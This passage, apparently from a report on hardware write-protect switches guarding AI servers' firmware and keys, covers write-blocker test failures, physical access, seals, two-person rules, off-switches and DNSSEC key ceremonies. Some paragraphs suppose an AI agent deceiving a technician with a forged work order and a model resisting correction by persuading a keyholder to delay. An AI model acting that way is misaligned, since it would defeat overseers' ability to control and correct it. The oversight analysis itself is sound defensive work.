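Those rules are harder to write than they sound. The NIST paper lists 21 write commands from seven successive versions of ATA, a standard for communicating with drives, and only four of them appear in every version. A blocker designed for an older version may not recognise newer commands. A command can also destroy a drive's contents without having "write" in its name, as SECURITY ERASE UNIT can. The project eventually defined the forbidden operations to include any that might cause a change, prepare for one, or are left undefined by the standard, so a blocker should reject unfamiliar commands by default.

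Tests found failures in products that worked well in ordinary use. *Test Results for HDL V0.4* (Office of Justice Programs, 2004) reports that a software write blocker stopped every command its documentation promised to stop, but let through five others that could change a drive's contents or make them inaccessible. Disk-copying tools rarely, if ever, used four of them. The fifth, Extended Write, appeared in PC start-up firmware only if the firmware had to handle drives larger than 8 gigabytes. In a separate test published by the Office of Justice Programs, a Digital Intelligence product blocked every write command but not every other command that could change the drive.

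Hardware write blockers have had lapses too. Slides from NIST (2006) list one that allowed a command to format a track, one of the rings on which a disk stores data. But *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Devices* (National Institute of Justice, 2006) reports that a blocker called MyKey NoWrite stopped every command that would have changed user or operating system data in every test case run.

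In *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, Livelsberger (2012) explained why the usual test of a write blocker can miss a fault. Users tried to save a file or format the drive, then looked for changes, but an operating system uses only a few of the available write commands. Livelsberger, who worked at NIST, wrote software that sent 15 write commands from the ATA standard and four from the SCSI standard, each to a different place on the drive. The location of any change showed which command had got through.

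He tested three blockers from leading manufacturers. With one of them, a single sector of the drive kept changing. The blocker stopped the usual SCSI write command but allowed a less common one, WRITE 16, over USB. It was running firmware from 2008, and the manufacturer later fixed the fault. Three devices are too few to estimate how often such faults occur.

Livelsberger was not very worried, because every operating system he had tested used the command that the device blocked. That is reasonable for an investigator, whose computer is not running software meant to damage the evidence. The same reasoning fails on a server where the agent has administrator rights, because a hostile program can send the unusual command, as his test software did.

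A write blocker can also pass its tests without being tested against the kind of attacker a write-protect switch is meant to stop. NIST (2004) received a comment that a malicious program could permanently damage a drive behind a blocker that met its draft specification. It replied that the specification assumed a user who was not trying to defeat the device, and revised several sections to make this clearer.

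These failures do not apply directly to the write-protect pin. The flash chip has far fewer commands, and its circuit blocks writes without relying on another computer to interpret the command first. But the tests are a reason to distrust a claim of protection based on one failed write, because it shows only how the device handles one command, and an intruder may have others to try.

### Changing a bit without writing to it

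Researchers have also shown that software can flip bits in a graphics processor's memory without writing to them, by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. No check on write commands can catch this, because the program never sends one for the affected bits.

A write-protect circuit blocks commands to erase or write, but the data is stored as electrical charge, which other activity in the chip can affect. This weakens the claim that an authority chain ends in physics. Whether any instruction can alter the key depends partly on how well the manufacturer has isolated one part of the chip from another. Engineers can test that isolation under many conditions, but showing that the chip ignores a write command does not prove that the key is safe from other instructions.

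The finding does not show that a program can alter the root key on the example server. Flash chips and graphics memory store charge differently, and the protected chip need not allow a program the same pattern of rapid access. The more direct risk is to the weights while the model is running. A disturbed bit might change the model's answers even though the file on the disk still matched its approved hash. Error-correcting memory can repair some of these changes.

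### Checks for a buyer or auditor

A buyer could test most of the claims about the example server's switch on a sample machine. That machine should hold nothing important, because a successful write to the firmware may stop the machine from starting.

1. Ask the maker for the circuit diagram and follow the write-protect line from the flash chip to the switch. If a security chip or another processor can drive the line, ask what makes it release the protection and who can update its firmware.
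2. Find the exact flash chip in its data sheet. Check that the write-protect contact still works as a lock in the data mode the server uses.
3. Copy the whole flash chip with an external reader and record its hash. Compare the protected range with the addresses of the root key and the first start-up code, since a range that ends too early leaves part of them writable.
4. Open the switch and change a harmless byte in the protected range, clearing the protection settings first. If this fails, something other than the switch may be blocking the write, and a later failure with the switch closed would prove little.
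5. Restore the byte and the settings, close the switch, and try to clear the settings, shrink the range, and erase and write a protected block. Repeat the attempts from the management controller if it can reach the chip.
6. Disconnect the power, restart the server and try again. This can reveal settings that do not survive a power cut, or a latch that the start-up code fails to close.
7. Read the chip again with the external reader. The hash should match the one from step 3. A report from the server's own software is weaker evidence.

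The same approach works for a drive that holds the weights, but the tester needs a much wider range of commands. According to *Write-Protected Drives* (2020), NIST's test software for write blockers also suits drives with built-in protection. NIST's *Hardware Write Block* (2017) links to published results for individual products, though NIST said in February 2026 that some were temporarily unavailable. Each result applies only to the model and firmware version tested, so the owner should repeat the test after updating the blocker.

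TRITON suggests a further check whenever someone has opened the switch for maintenance. Before closing it, the engineer should use a separate reader to compare the chip's contents with the approved image. Otherwise the switch may lock an intruder's change in place. The engineer should then turn the power off completely to clear anything loaded into working memory during the maintenance.

An alarm can help when somebody has forgotten to close the switch. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators of Tricon controllers to display one whenever the key was in the program position. On the example server, an alarm that depends on the operating system would be a firmware-read device, and an intruder with administrator rights could suppress it. A front-panel lamp wired directly to the switch would stay lit whatever the software did.

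## Who can reach the switch, and who should hold it

If no program can move the switch, the firmware's safety depends on the people who can reach the switch and on the building around it. Many US organisations faced this problem in 2026, when intruders used the internet to change the programs in industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Some of these controllers have a physical mode switch, like the key in the TRITON attack. On 7 April, seven US agencies issued a joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they updated on 22 July. Their advice included turning that switch to RUN.

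### Altered controllers and the advice to use RUN

The agencies attribute the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran. The intruders rented servers abroad, installed the manufacturers' programming software, and connected to controllers made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and then changed or deleted parts of the logic. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning. The intruders also falsified the readings on operators' screens. At one site they loaded a file that kept the logic for later stages of the process but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits.

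Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The agencies give no total for 2026, but a similar campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices. The security firm Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell controllers exposed online, about three-quarters of them in US networks (Jacobs, *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*). By August, several towns in Minnesota and Michigan had reported malware on the computers that monitor and adjust their water quality (Davison, 2026, *Nation-state attackers target US water systems*).

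ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, a group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The servers that Unit 42 traced ran genuine engineering software, so their traffic resembled an ordinary maintenance session, and network defences had difficulty telling these intruders from engineers. A mode switch doesn't need to make that distinction, because it depends only on whether somebody is standing at the controller.

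The agencies advise owners to leave the switch at RUN, move it to PROGRAM or REMOTE only during an update, and turn it back immediately afterwards. Rockwell Automation (2026) had already told customers on 20 March to use RUN and to store copies of their project files offline. The agencies and Rockwell also tell owners to take the controllers off the public internet, which would have blocked this route whatever the switch's position. Nobody has published the positions of the victims' switches, so we cannot tell from the campaign how many attacks RUN would have stopped.

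In July the agencies added a warning that switching the controller to RUN "will lock in" the project file already on it. An owner who turns the switch without checking that file may protect the intruder's version. Restoring a backup first may not remove the malicious logic, since the backup may contain it too.

To follow this advice, somebody has to travel to the controller, have a copy of the program that they trust, understand the logic well enough to notice one overridden limit, and remember to turn the switch back. Some owners rely on outside firms that monitor and maintain their equipment over the internet, and the agencies warn that these firms may not know about the threat. A firm that has always made its changes remotely has a reason to leave the switch at REMOTE. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported growing support for stricter oversight of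 utilities and more money for them, and both would affect whether anyone follows the advice.

### People who need no special tools

The most ordinary danger is that a careless operator leaves the switch open, as happened with the key switch in the TRITON attack. On the example server, a technician might open the switch to install a new root key, get called away to another building and not come back until the next day. The firmware would be writable all night, even though the hardware worked as designed.

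An insider can do more with the same access. Someone who can enter the server room and has administrator credentials can open the switch, install their own root key and close the switch again. The switch then protects the insider's key. The company can make this harder by giving the cabinet key to someone who has no administrator rights on the server, so that neither person can replace the root key alone.

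Someone with neither the cabinet key nor the credentials can try to deceive a person who has them. A program can't move the switch, but it can send a message to someone who can. If the AI agent on the example server also handles maintenance tickets, it could issue a work order that looks like all the earlier ones, with a plausible reason and the hash of the firmware it has chosen. A technician who checks that hash on the server's own screen is relying on the software that made the request.

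The remedy is to keep the approval separate from the machine under repair. The order can come through a system that the agent does not administer, and the technician can check the firmware against a hash from a separate device or a printed sheet. Calling a known number also helps if someone there has reviewed the change. Without such checks, a technician still operates the switch, but whoever wrote the work order decides what the technician does.

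A thief may ignore the switch and take the disk that holds the weights. Encrypting the disk helps only if the thief can't get the key. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) tested a laptop and a desktop that each used a separate security chip on the motherboard to protect the disk key. They decrypted both disks with less than ten minutes of access to each machine, the ability to start it from a USB stick, and jumper cables costing at most $5. Computers that also require a PIN resist this attack.

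The study suggests how little time an intruder needs inside a machine, although it did not involve a write-protect switch. Ten minutes is also enough to open a case and move a switch. A company that allows unsupervised visits to its server room should therefore assume that any visitor can change the firmware.

Physical access still limits the scale of an attack. At ten minutes a machine, changing 1,000 servers by hand would take

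$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10\ \text{min}}{60} \approx 167\ \text{hours}$$

or about a week without sleep or interruption. A remote intruder with a stolen credential could send the same command to all 1,000 at once.

### Three tiers of adversary

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of hardware controls, classifies attackers with greater resources more systematically, as commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, or states. It covers adversaries who already have the chip and want to escape a rule that someone else built into it. The last column below applies these tiers to the example server.

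| Adversary | Likely methods | What protection should achieve | Position regarding the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting duties | Altering poorly protected firmware, disguising its work, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance | The company can open its own switch, and only a seal or an inspection would reveal it |
| Well-resourced non-state group | Measuring a chip's power use to extract secrets, disturbing its voltage to skip a check | Make evasion cost more than compliance | Once inside the case, the group needs none of these methods to move the switch |
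| State with a semiconductor laboratory | Editing circuits, probing the chip, planting a flaw during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find | The state may replace the flash chip or tamper with it before delivery |

Ansari argues that tamper resistance need not be perfect to be useful. Even a capable state would find it implausibly expensive to edit thousands of chips one by one. A flaw planted during design or manufacturing is more serious because it can affect an entire production run. A write-protect switch would not help in that case, because it would preserve whatever the factory delivered.

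*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes a laboratory attack that used a laser on a single RP2350, a microcontroller designed by Raspberry Pi. The attack recovered a 128-bit test secret that the chip's access settings were supposed to protect. The attacker had to possess the device, damage it to expose the back of the chip, and use a setup costing about $250,000. Plin concluded that firmware cannot fully prevent the attack.

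The switch on the example server is a poor target for such equipment. Anyone with the server on a laboratory bench can move the switch by hand, and the root key it protects is a public key, so there is no secret to extract. However, a successful laboratory attack on a device that holds a private signing key may let the attacker approve firmware for every machine that trusts the key. A company worried about attacks by states should therefore spend more on guarding its signing equipment than on hardening each server's switch against lasers.

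### Locks, seals and sensors

A lock delays anyone trying to reach the switch, and a seal shows afterwards that someone did. Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard for the most capable adversaries, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material. This standard suits a switch because its owner can seldom make a server case impossible to open but can make it hard to open without leaving a trace.

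A seal helps detect tampering only if someone checks it. If an inspector visits every 30 days, an intruder may have almost that long before anyone discovers a broken seal. The inspector must also know the number or signature that belongs on the seal, or an intruder can replace the seal with a similar one.

A sensor can shorten the delay by reporting when a door opens. AGCO's *Logic Box*, Ontario's standard for gaming terminals, requires the circuits that affect a game's outcome to be in a separately locked box inside the cabinet, with a key used for nothing else and an electronic security switch as the sensor. On the example server, the sensor should report to another machine that the server's software can't reach.

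The records of who entered the room need similar protection. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2025) shows its existing rules beside a draft revision. The existing rules require the server for centrally run games to be in a secure area, and a second copy of the access log to be kept outside that area, where the person entering can't reach it. Operators may omit the copy if nobody can alter the first log. For some of these games, a dedicated camera must also record each entry, and operators must keep the footage for at least seven days.

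The draft would remove the explicit requirements for a second log and a camera. Operators would still have to record each person's identity and time of access, protect the log from unauthorised alteration, and keep it for 90 days. They would have more freedom in how they protect the record, but the principle behind the older rule is sound for an AI server, because an insider who can edit the only log can open the switch and then erase the evidence of their visit.

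### The sealed logic boards of gaming machines

Gambling regulation is a close precedent for protecting a program on somebody else's premises. A casino operates the machines and could profit by changing their programs, while players cannot inspect the software and depend on a third party to do so. Regulators therefore limit physical access to the memory as well as approving its contents.

A US federal regulation for Class II gaming, which covers bingo and similar games, requires makers to protect flash memory that serves as read-only memory. According to the text that LegalFix reproduces, they must write-protect it or guard it against unauthorised modification in some other way. The regulation also requires removable program storage to pass an integrity check after every restart. If the check fails, the affected part of the system must lock up.

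The Indiana Administrative Code's *Tape sealed areas* restricts who may reach the memory by requiring logic boards and memory chips to be in a locked area sealed with evidence tape. An enforcement agent applies the tape, which bears the date and the agent's signature and identification number, and only an enforcement agent may remove it.

The West Virginia Code's *Repairs to logic board or circuitry* sets out the procedure for a repair:

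1. Authorised staff from the state commission attend, and only they may break the seal.
2. A technician repairs or replaces the board while they watch.
3. The commission tests the software chips before it seals the area again.
4. Within 24 hours the technician reports the serial number of any new board and the number of the new seal.

The technician can do the work but cannot open the protected area alone. The Mississippi Administrative Code similarly requires an agent to be present before anyone breaks a seal. In both states the regulator's power comes from the requirement that it be present, and it does not have to hold the only key or perform the repair.

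The rules also cover damaged seals. The South Dakota Legislature's *Notification of broken seals on logic board* requires operators to report in writing any break they notice during routine maintenance, unless a repair explains it. In West Virginia, the licence holder must report the damage promptly, and the commission then disables the terminal until it finishes investigating. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires the casino itself to deactivate the machine unless the regulator allows otherwise.

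A regulator could treat the switch on an AI server in the same way. It would seal the switch and the flash chip, attend when the owner replaced the root key, and check the chip's new contents against an approved hash before resealing the case. This would protect less of an AI system's behaviour than of a slot machine's, because the agent's memory has to remain writable. A regulator can also test a gaming program against its required odds, but nobody has an equally exact specification for a large model's weights.

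Automatic shutdown after a broken seal also has a drawback, because anyone who can reach the tape can stop the machine by tearing it. That may be tolerable for one slot machine on a supervised casino floor, but a vandal in a server room could disable a whole service. Whether a broken seal on an AI server leads to an immediate shutdown or an immediate inspection should therefore depend on what the server does.

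### Requiring two people

A designer can enforce a two-person rule with two lock switches, each with its own key, wired in parallel between the flash chip's write-protect pin and ground. Either switch can hold the pin low, so the settings stay locked until both people open theirs. Someone with access to the inside of the case could still cut the wires, so the switches and wiring need a sealed enclosure.

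Requiring everyone's agreement makes a wrongful change less likely, but it also makes a necessary change easier to block. Suppose that each person has an assumed 1% chance of wrongly agreeing to open the switch and a 5% chance of being absent when the server urgently needs a correction. If any two of three people can open it, and their failures are independent, the chance of a wrongful opening is about 0.03%, the same as for the theft of two out of three signing keys. The calculation for a blocked correction has the same form:

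$$P(\text{blocked correction}) = 3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

| Who must agree | Wrongful opening | Blocked correction |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| All three people | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

On these assumptions, requiring two out of three people is better than relying on one person in both respects. As with signing keys, the advantage depends on the people failing independently, and three people with the same manager may all believe the same forged work order. People from different organisations are more likely to fail independently, but they are harder to gather at one machine.

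Cryptography can let signers approve from a distance. Ansari discusses proposals to require several governments to sign before a large training run can start, and compares them with the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype, and the proposals do not specify what happens if one signatory does not respond. A signature also does not show that anyone has looked at the machine, so a quorum of remote signers cannot replace the agent who checks the seal.

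### Blocking changes and stopping operation

The proposals that give outsiders the most power over AI chips are for stopping the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) develops the earlier firmware licensing scheme into circuits spread throughout the chip. Each circuit, or security block, controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data or adding numbers.

As before, each licence signed by an outside authoriser adds to an allowance that falls with use. In this design, every block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, and checks licences against a public key built into its circuits. When a block's allowance runs out, its part of the chip stops. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location and has no internet connection.

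A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors by Petrie's estimate. A chip with 10,000 of them would use

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ansari considers the estimate tight once designers add defences against power measurement and voltage glitches, and rates such off-switches as still needing research and development.

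NVIDIA opposes built-in kill switches in principle. In a 2025 post on the company's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that they would create single points of failure and be a "gift to hackers". He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials recover the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

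Petrie's design addresses part of this objection. Each chip has thousands of blocks, so breaking one does not unlock the chip, and a published specification would remove the secrecy that Reber criticises. But the authoriser could still be a single point of failure. Anyone who stole its signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie proposes requiring several signers, as in the earlier scheme, keeping backups in several places, and using separate keys for different batches of chips. Licences would last for days, and couriers could carry them on storage devices if the network failed.

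Reber's complaint about control is harder to answer, because this kind of off-switch works only if the owner cannot control it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument, since buyers may avoid chips that a foreign government can stop, but owners would lose control regardless of that interest. The objection does not apply to a write-protect switch that the owner can see, reach and refuse to open. It partly applies to a switch under a regulator's seal, although an official at one machine cannot secretly disable thousands of others.

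The two powers also fail in different ways:

| Situation | Power to block changes | Power to stop operation |
|---|---|---|
| The holder does nothing | The server keeps running its present version | The chip halts when its allowance runs out |
| Somebody proposes a harmful update | The holder can prevent its installation | The holder can stop the chip from running it |
| The installed model is already harmful | The holder has no remedy, and a closed switch keeps the model in place | The holder can halt it |
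| The holder abuses the power | The server may miss corrections | The owner loses the use of the machine |

Neither power lets its holder choose what the server does next. That requires approving a new version, usually with a signing key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats chip licensing as a tool for cases where the risks warrant it or governments are dealing with less trusted parties. It also calls for protection against tampering, possibly by states, and for limits on what outsiders can learn about an owner's work.

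### Choosing the holder

Who should hold the switch depends on whom it is meant to stop. If the danger is a remote intruder or the AI agent, the owner of the example server is the natural choice, because the owner controls the building, can check the seal every day and suffers directly if somebody changes the root key. But if the owner holds the switch, the public has no assurance about the owner, who can open it at any time.

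The developer of the model knows which weights it has approved, but it has no staff in most of its customers' server rooms. A signing key lets it approve changes without being there. The chip maker also lacks staff in most of these rooms, and it already signs the firmware for its own parts. If it also controlled the switches, it could block changes to machines belonging to thousands of other companies.

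A regulator is better suited to hold the switch when outsiders need protection from the owner, as players do from a casino. Control across borders is harder to accept. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist letting the few states that produce them disable the chips remotely, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely switch off their nuclear plants. A national inspector who seals switches inside the country would raise fewer sovereignty concerns, though foreign governments might not trust the result.

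Whoever holds the switch can also block a needed correction. Suppose the approved hash of the weights is in the read-only region, and the developer discovers that the model helps users commit a serious crime. The corrected weights cannot run until somebody turns off write protection and replaces the hash. An owner who dislikes the new model may refuse, and a dispute between two keyholders may delay the change for weeks. If the model resisted the correction, it would only have to persuade the holder to wait, which is easier than persuading a careful person to make an unauthorised change.

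Separating the powers reduces this danger. The owner could hold the switch, the developer could sign new weights, and a regulator could have authority to order the server off if the owner refused an urgent correction. If the server's location is known, an inspector could enforce that order by disconnecting the power, so the regulator would not need a circuit inside the chip. For a private server that affects only its owner, two employees with separate keys and credentials would be enough. If the public depends on the server, it would be better to follow the model of gaming machines and put the owner's switch behind a seal that only an outside inspector may break.

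## What it costs to need a person at the machine

Someone has to go to the server each time its protected contents change, no matter who holds the switch. That is a short walk for one server, but a company with thousands has to decide how many visits it can manage and how long a repair can wait for one.

### Visiting 25,000 servers

Suppose a company owns 200,000 accelerators, the processors that run AI models, and puts eight in each server. It then has 25,000 servers. If a technician takes ten minutes to open a server's switch, install an update and close the switch again, one update to the whole fleet takes

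$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 10\ \text{min}}{60} \approx 4{,}170\ \text{hours}$$

Fifty technicians provide 400 hours of work in an eight-hour shift, so they need roughly ten shifts to update every server. At one shift each weekday, the last server gets its update about two weeks after the first.

The ten minutes and the fifty technicians are assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with both:

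| Time per server | Total work | Shifts for 10 technicians | Shifts for 50 | Shifts for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 833 hours | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes | 4,167 hours | 52 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 30 minutes | 12,500 hours | 156 | 31 | 7.8 |

Two minutes might be enough if the switch is behind a small locked door on the front panel. Thirty minutes is more realistic if the technician has to slide the server out, compare the chip with an approved image on a separate reader, and apply a new seal. Requiring two people to attend doubles the hours in every row.

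Delay and mistakes are bigger obstacles than wages. Updating 25,000 servers every month, at ten minutes each, would take 50,000 hours a year. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is $3 million, or $120 per server, which is small compared with the price of a machine with eight accelerators. But if technicians forget to close one switch in every thousand, each round of updates leaves 25 servers writable.

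### Repair by hand after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. TechFinitive's *What caused the CrowdStrike outage and what happens next* reports that the update went out at 04:09 UTC and that the company halted it by 05:27. According to Microsoft, it reached 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that this was less than 1% of Windows machines.

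The computers crashed, and many kept crashing when they restarted, so administrators often could not send them a fix over the network. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that somebody had to apply the fix on each computer unless the administrator found a way to automate it. Microsoft released a tool that put a small version of Windows on a USB drive. The computer started from that drive and the tool deleted the faulty file, according to MSPoweruser's *CrowdStrike says "a significant number" of impacted Windows devices are now back*. Administrators could also start machines from a local network. TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike* reported that repeated restarts sometimes fixed virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, though some needed as many as 15 attempts.

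CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July, six days after the outage, that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online again. In *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, Foley (2024) expected the full clean-up to take weeks or even months.

At ten minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours. The work went as fast as it did because thousands of organisations made repairs at the same time, each with its own staff. A company with one large fleet doesn't have that much labour available unless it keeps extra staff for such repairs.

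A planned update is easier in most respects than recovering from the CrowdStrike outage. The servers are still running and stand in rows in a few buildings, and the company can choose the order and have technicians ready. CrowdStrike's customers had to find broken machines in airports, hospitals and shops, with no warning. But they only had to delete a file, and most did not have to open a case. The outage is therefore a poor guide to how many minutes a planned visit takes, but better evidence of how long the last few machines can take.

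The outage also counts against automatic updates, since one caused it. If each computer had needed someone there to approve the file, people would have seen the first crashes and stopped approving it. But releasing the file to 1% of the machines and waiting an hour would probably have revealed the same fault without anyone having to visit them. A write-protect switch on the firmware would not have prevented the crashes, because the faulty file was data read by a program on the disk.

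### Waiting while a flaw stays open

The two weeks matter most when an update fixes a flaw that attackers know about. Publishing the update can reveal the flaw to them, because they can compare the new firmware with the old and see what the maker corrected.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody uses the flaw against a fleet that still has unrepaired servers. The chance of an attack before the work ends is

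$$1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 13\%$$

for a two-week round of visits, and 1% for a remote update that takes a day. The visits add about 12 percentage points of risk. If an attack and a faulty update would do equal damage, waiting pays only when there is more than a 12% chance that the update has a fault which the delay would reveal in time. Few updates from a competent maker are that bad. If the daily chance of attack is only 0.01%, however, the visits add 0.13 points, and a fault in one update out of 700 would justify them.

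A closed write-protect switch reduces some of the harm from an unpatched flaw, because a restart brings back the stored firmware, but it does not stop an intruder from copying the weights in the meantime.

European law favours prompt security fixes. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, a category that covers hardware and software, to make it possible to correct vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these must include automatic updates that are on by default and install within an appropriate time. In the wording reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, users must also have an easy way to opt out and be able to postpone updates temporarily.

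The regulation has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but as adopted, its product requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Even then, they may not require automatic updates on AI servers, because a recital (an explanatory statement before the regulation's articles) excludes products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, including products for professional networks.

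An owner who closes a switch is in effect opting out of updates or postponing them, which the regulation allows. A maker that shipped consumer devices with the switch closed over all the firmware would find it harder to comply, because automatic updates could not be the default. Automatic updates would still be possible if the switch protected only the root key.

### Visits only for rare changes

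The remedy requiring the least labor is the division Chrome OS makes, in which the switch protects the root key and the first start-up code while signatures control the rest. Over four years, monthly visits to the example fleet would take 200,000 hours, while one visit per server to replace the root key would take 4,170.

Even that visit may be unnecessary. Chromium's designers planned to change root keys only in new models, so an owner who replaces servers every few years could install the new key before each machine enters service. Technicians would then visit working servers only after an emergency, such as when someone steals the private root key or finds a flaw in the protected code.

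The company still needs people for that emergency. If it employs only ten technicians because visits are rare, they need 52 shifts, or more than ten weeks, to replace the key on every server. It could keep a contract for temporary staff, or shut down the most exposed servers until somebody reaches them.

Whoever holds the signing keys could then authorize most updates without any physical act. A company that wants to require a person's physical act for these updates too can put the physical barrier where it signs them.

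### The DNSSEC key ceremony

The internet has worked this way for years. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC extends DNS with signatures, so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain from the root zone, the top of the naming system, down through .com and similar domains. Machines called resolvers look up names for users and check the chain against a public key they already hold, called the trust anchor.

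Trust in the root zone depends on the matching private key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key and seldom signs anything with it. PTI uses it to approve a second key, which the company Verisign uses to sign the contents of the root zone. Verisign changes the second key every 90 days, while the first key had changed only once before 2026, according to the March 2025 post in CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

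Four times a year, people meet in a guarded room to use the top signing key for the internet's domain name system. The key is kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the private key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing: a ceremony administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a system administrator and three crypto officers. The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the part of ICANN that runs IANA.

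The ceremony proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Verisign sends a request containing the public keys it wants approved for the next quarter. PTI's security staff compute its hash and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, then the safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Neither can enter alone.
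3. One safe controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the hardware security module. Another opens the credentials safe, which contains the crypto officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may hold both combinations.
4. Three of the facility's seven crypto officers open their boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator holds. Inside, in a tamper-evident bag, are the credentials that authorise the module to work.
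5. The officers activate the module by inserting their credentials one at a time, and they stay while it is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344. Since that number is public, the protection comes from the cards and the people guarding them.
6. The staff load the request from portable storage. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, or the signing computer verifies a link to the previous request.
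7. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day period in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive periods overlap.
8. The staff copy the result to portable storage and deactivate the module. Before anyone leaves, the equipment and credentials go back into sealed bags and then into the safes.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents a ceremony on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California. IANA allotted four hours to it and published the script, the logs and footage from three cameras. Because a change of the top key was due in October, the participants signed alternative sets of keys for going ahead, staying in the current phase and backing out. If the change had gone wrong, Verisign could have reversed it without waiting for another ceremony.

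The ceremonies do not always go to plan. A crypto officer wrote in *DNS Root Key Signing*, published by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the 57th ceremony was the first in their two years without an exception to the script.

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) claims that the chance of finding a dishonest group able to use the key is below one in a million, if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to check. The group needs at least three of seven crypto officers and one person from each of four other roles. With two candidates for each of those roles, the chance is

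$$P(\text{at least 3 of 7}) \times (1 - 0.95^2)^4 \approx 0.0038 \times 0.00009 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in three million. The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent, so it does not cover a government that pressures them all at once.

A ceremony with nine people working for four hours takes 36 hours of work, or 144 hours a year, not counting travel and preparation. One round of visits to the example fleet takes 29 times as long. The ceremony takes the same amount of work whether a thousand or a hundred million machines rely on the key.

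A key ceremony is far too slow for an urgent repair, since the policy only requires the operator to be able to hold one with 30 days' notice. DNS can still change daily because Verisign can sign the changes with a key that the ceremony approved. Verisign's authority expires unless the participants keep meeting. This limits how long a stolen Verisign key stays useful, but a missed ceremony could eventually make resolvers reject correct answers. To reduce that risk, if the operator has reason to doubt that later ceremonies can take place, the policy lets it sign further ahead than usual and hold those signatures back until they are due.

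### What each machine loses

With a switch on every server, one person's mistake affects one server, whereas a wrongly approved update or a stolen key at a remote gate affects every machine that trusts the gate. PTI has planned for this in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), which covers both compromise and loss of the top key.

The ceremony protects only the private key. Each resolver keeps its own copy of the public key, usually as ordinary data on a disk. An intruder with administrator rights can replace that copy or turn off the checking, however secure the ceremony is. An AI server would have the same weakness, so a remote gate still needs a switch or fuses on the server to protect the public key.

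Protecting the key makes it harder to replace. Many resolvers update their trust anchor automatically, using the old key to verify the new one, but this works only if software can write to where the key is stored. Others receive the new key in a software update, and on some an administrator enters it by hand.

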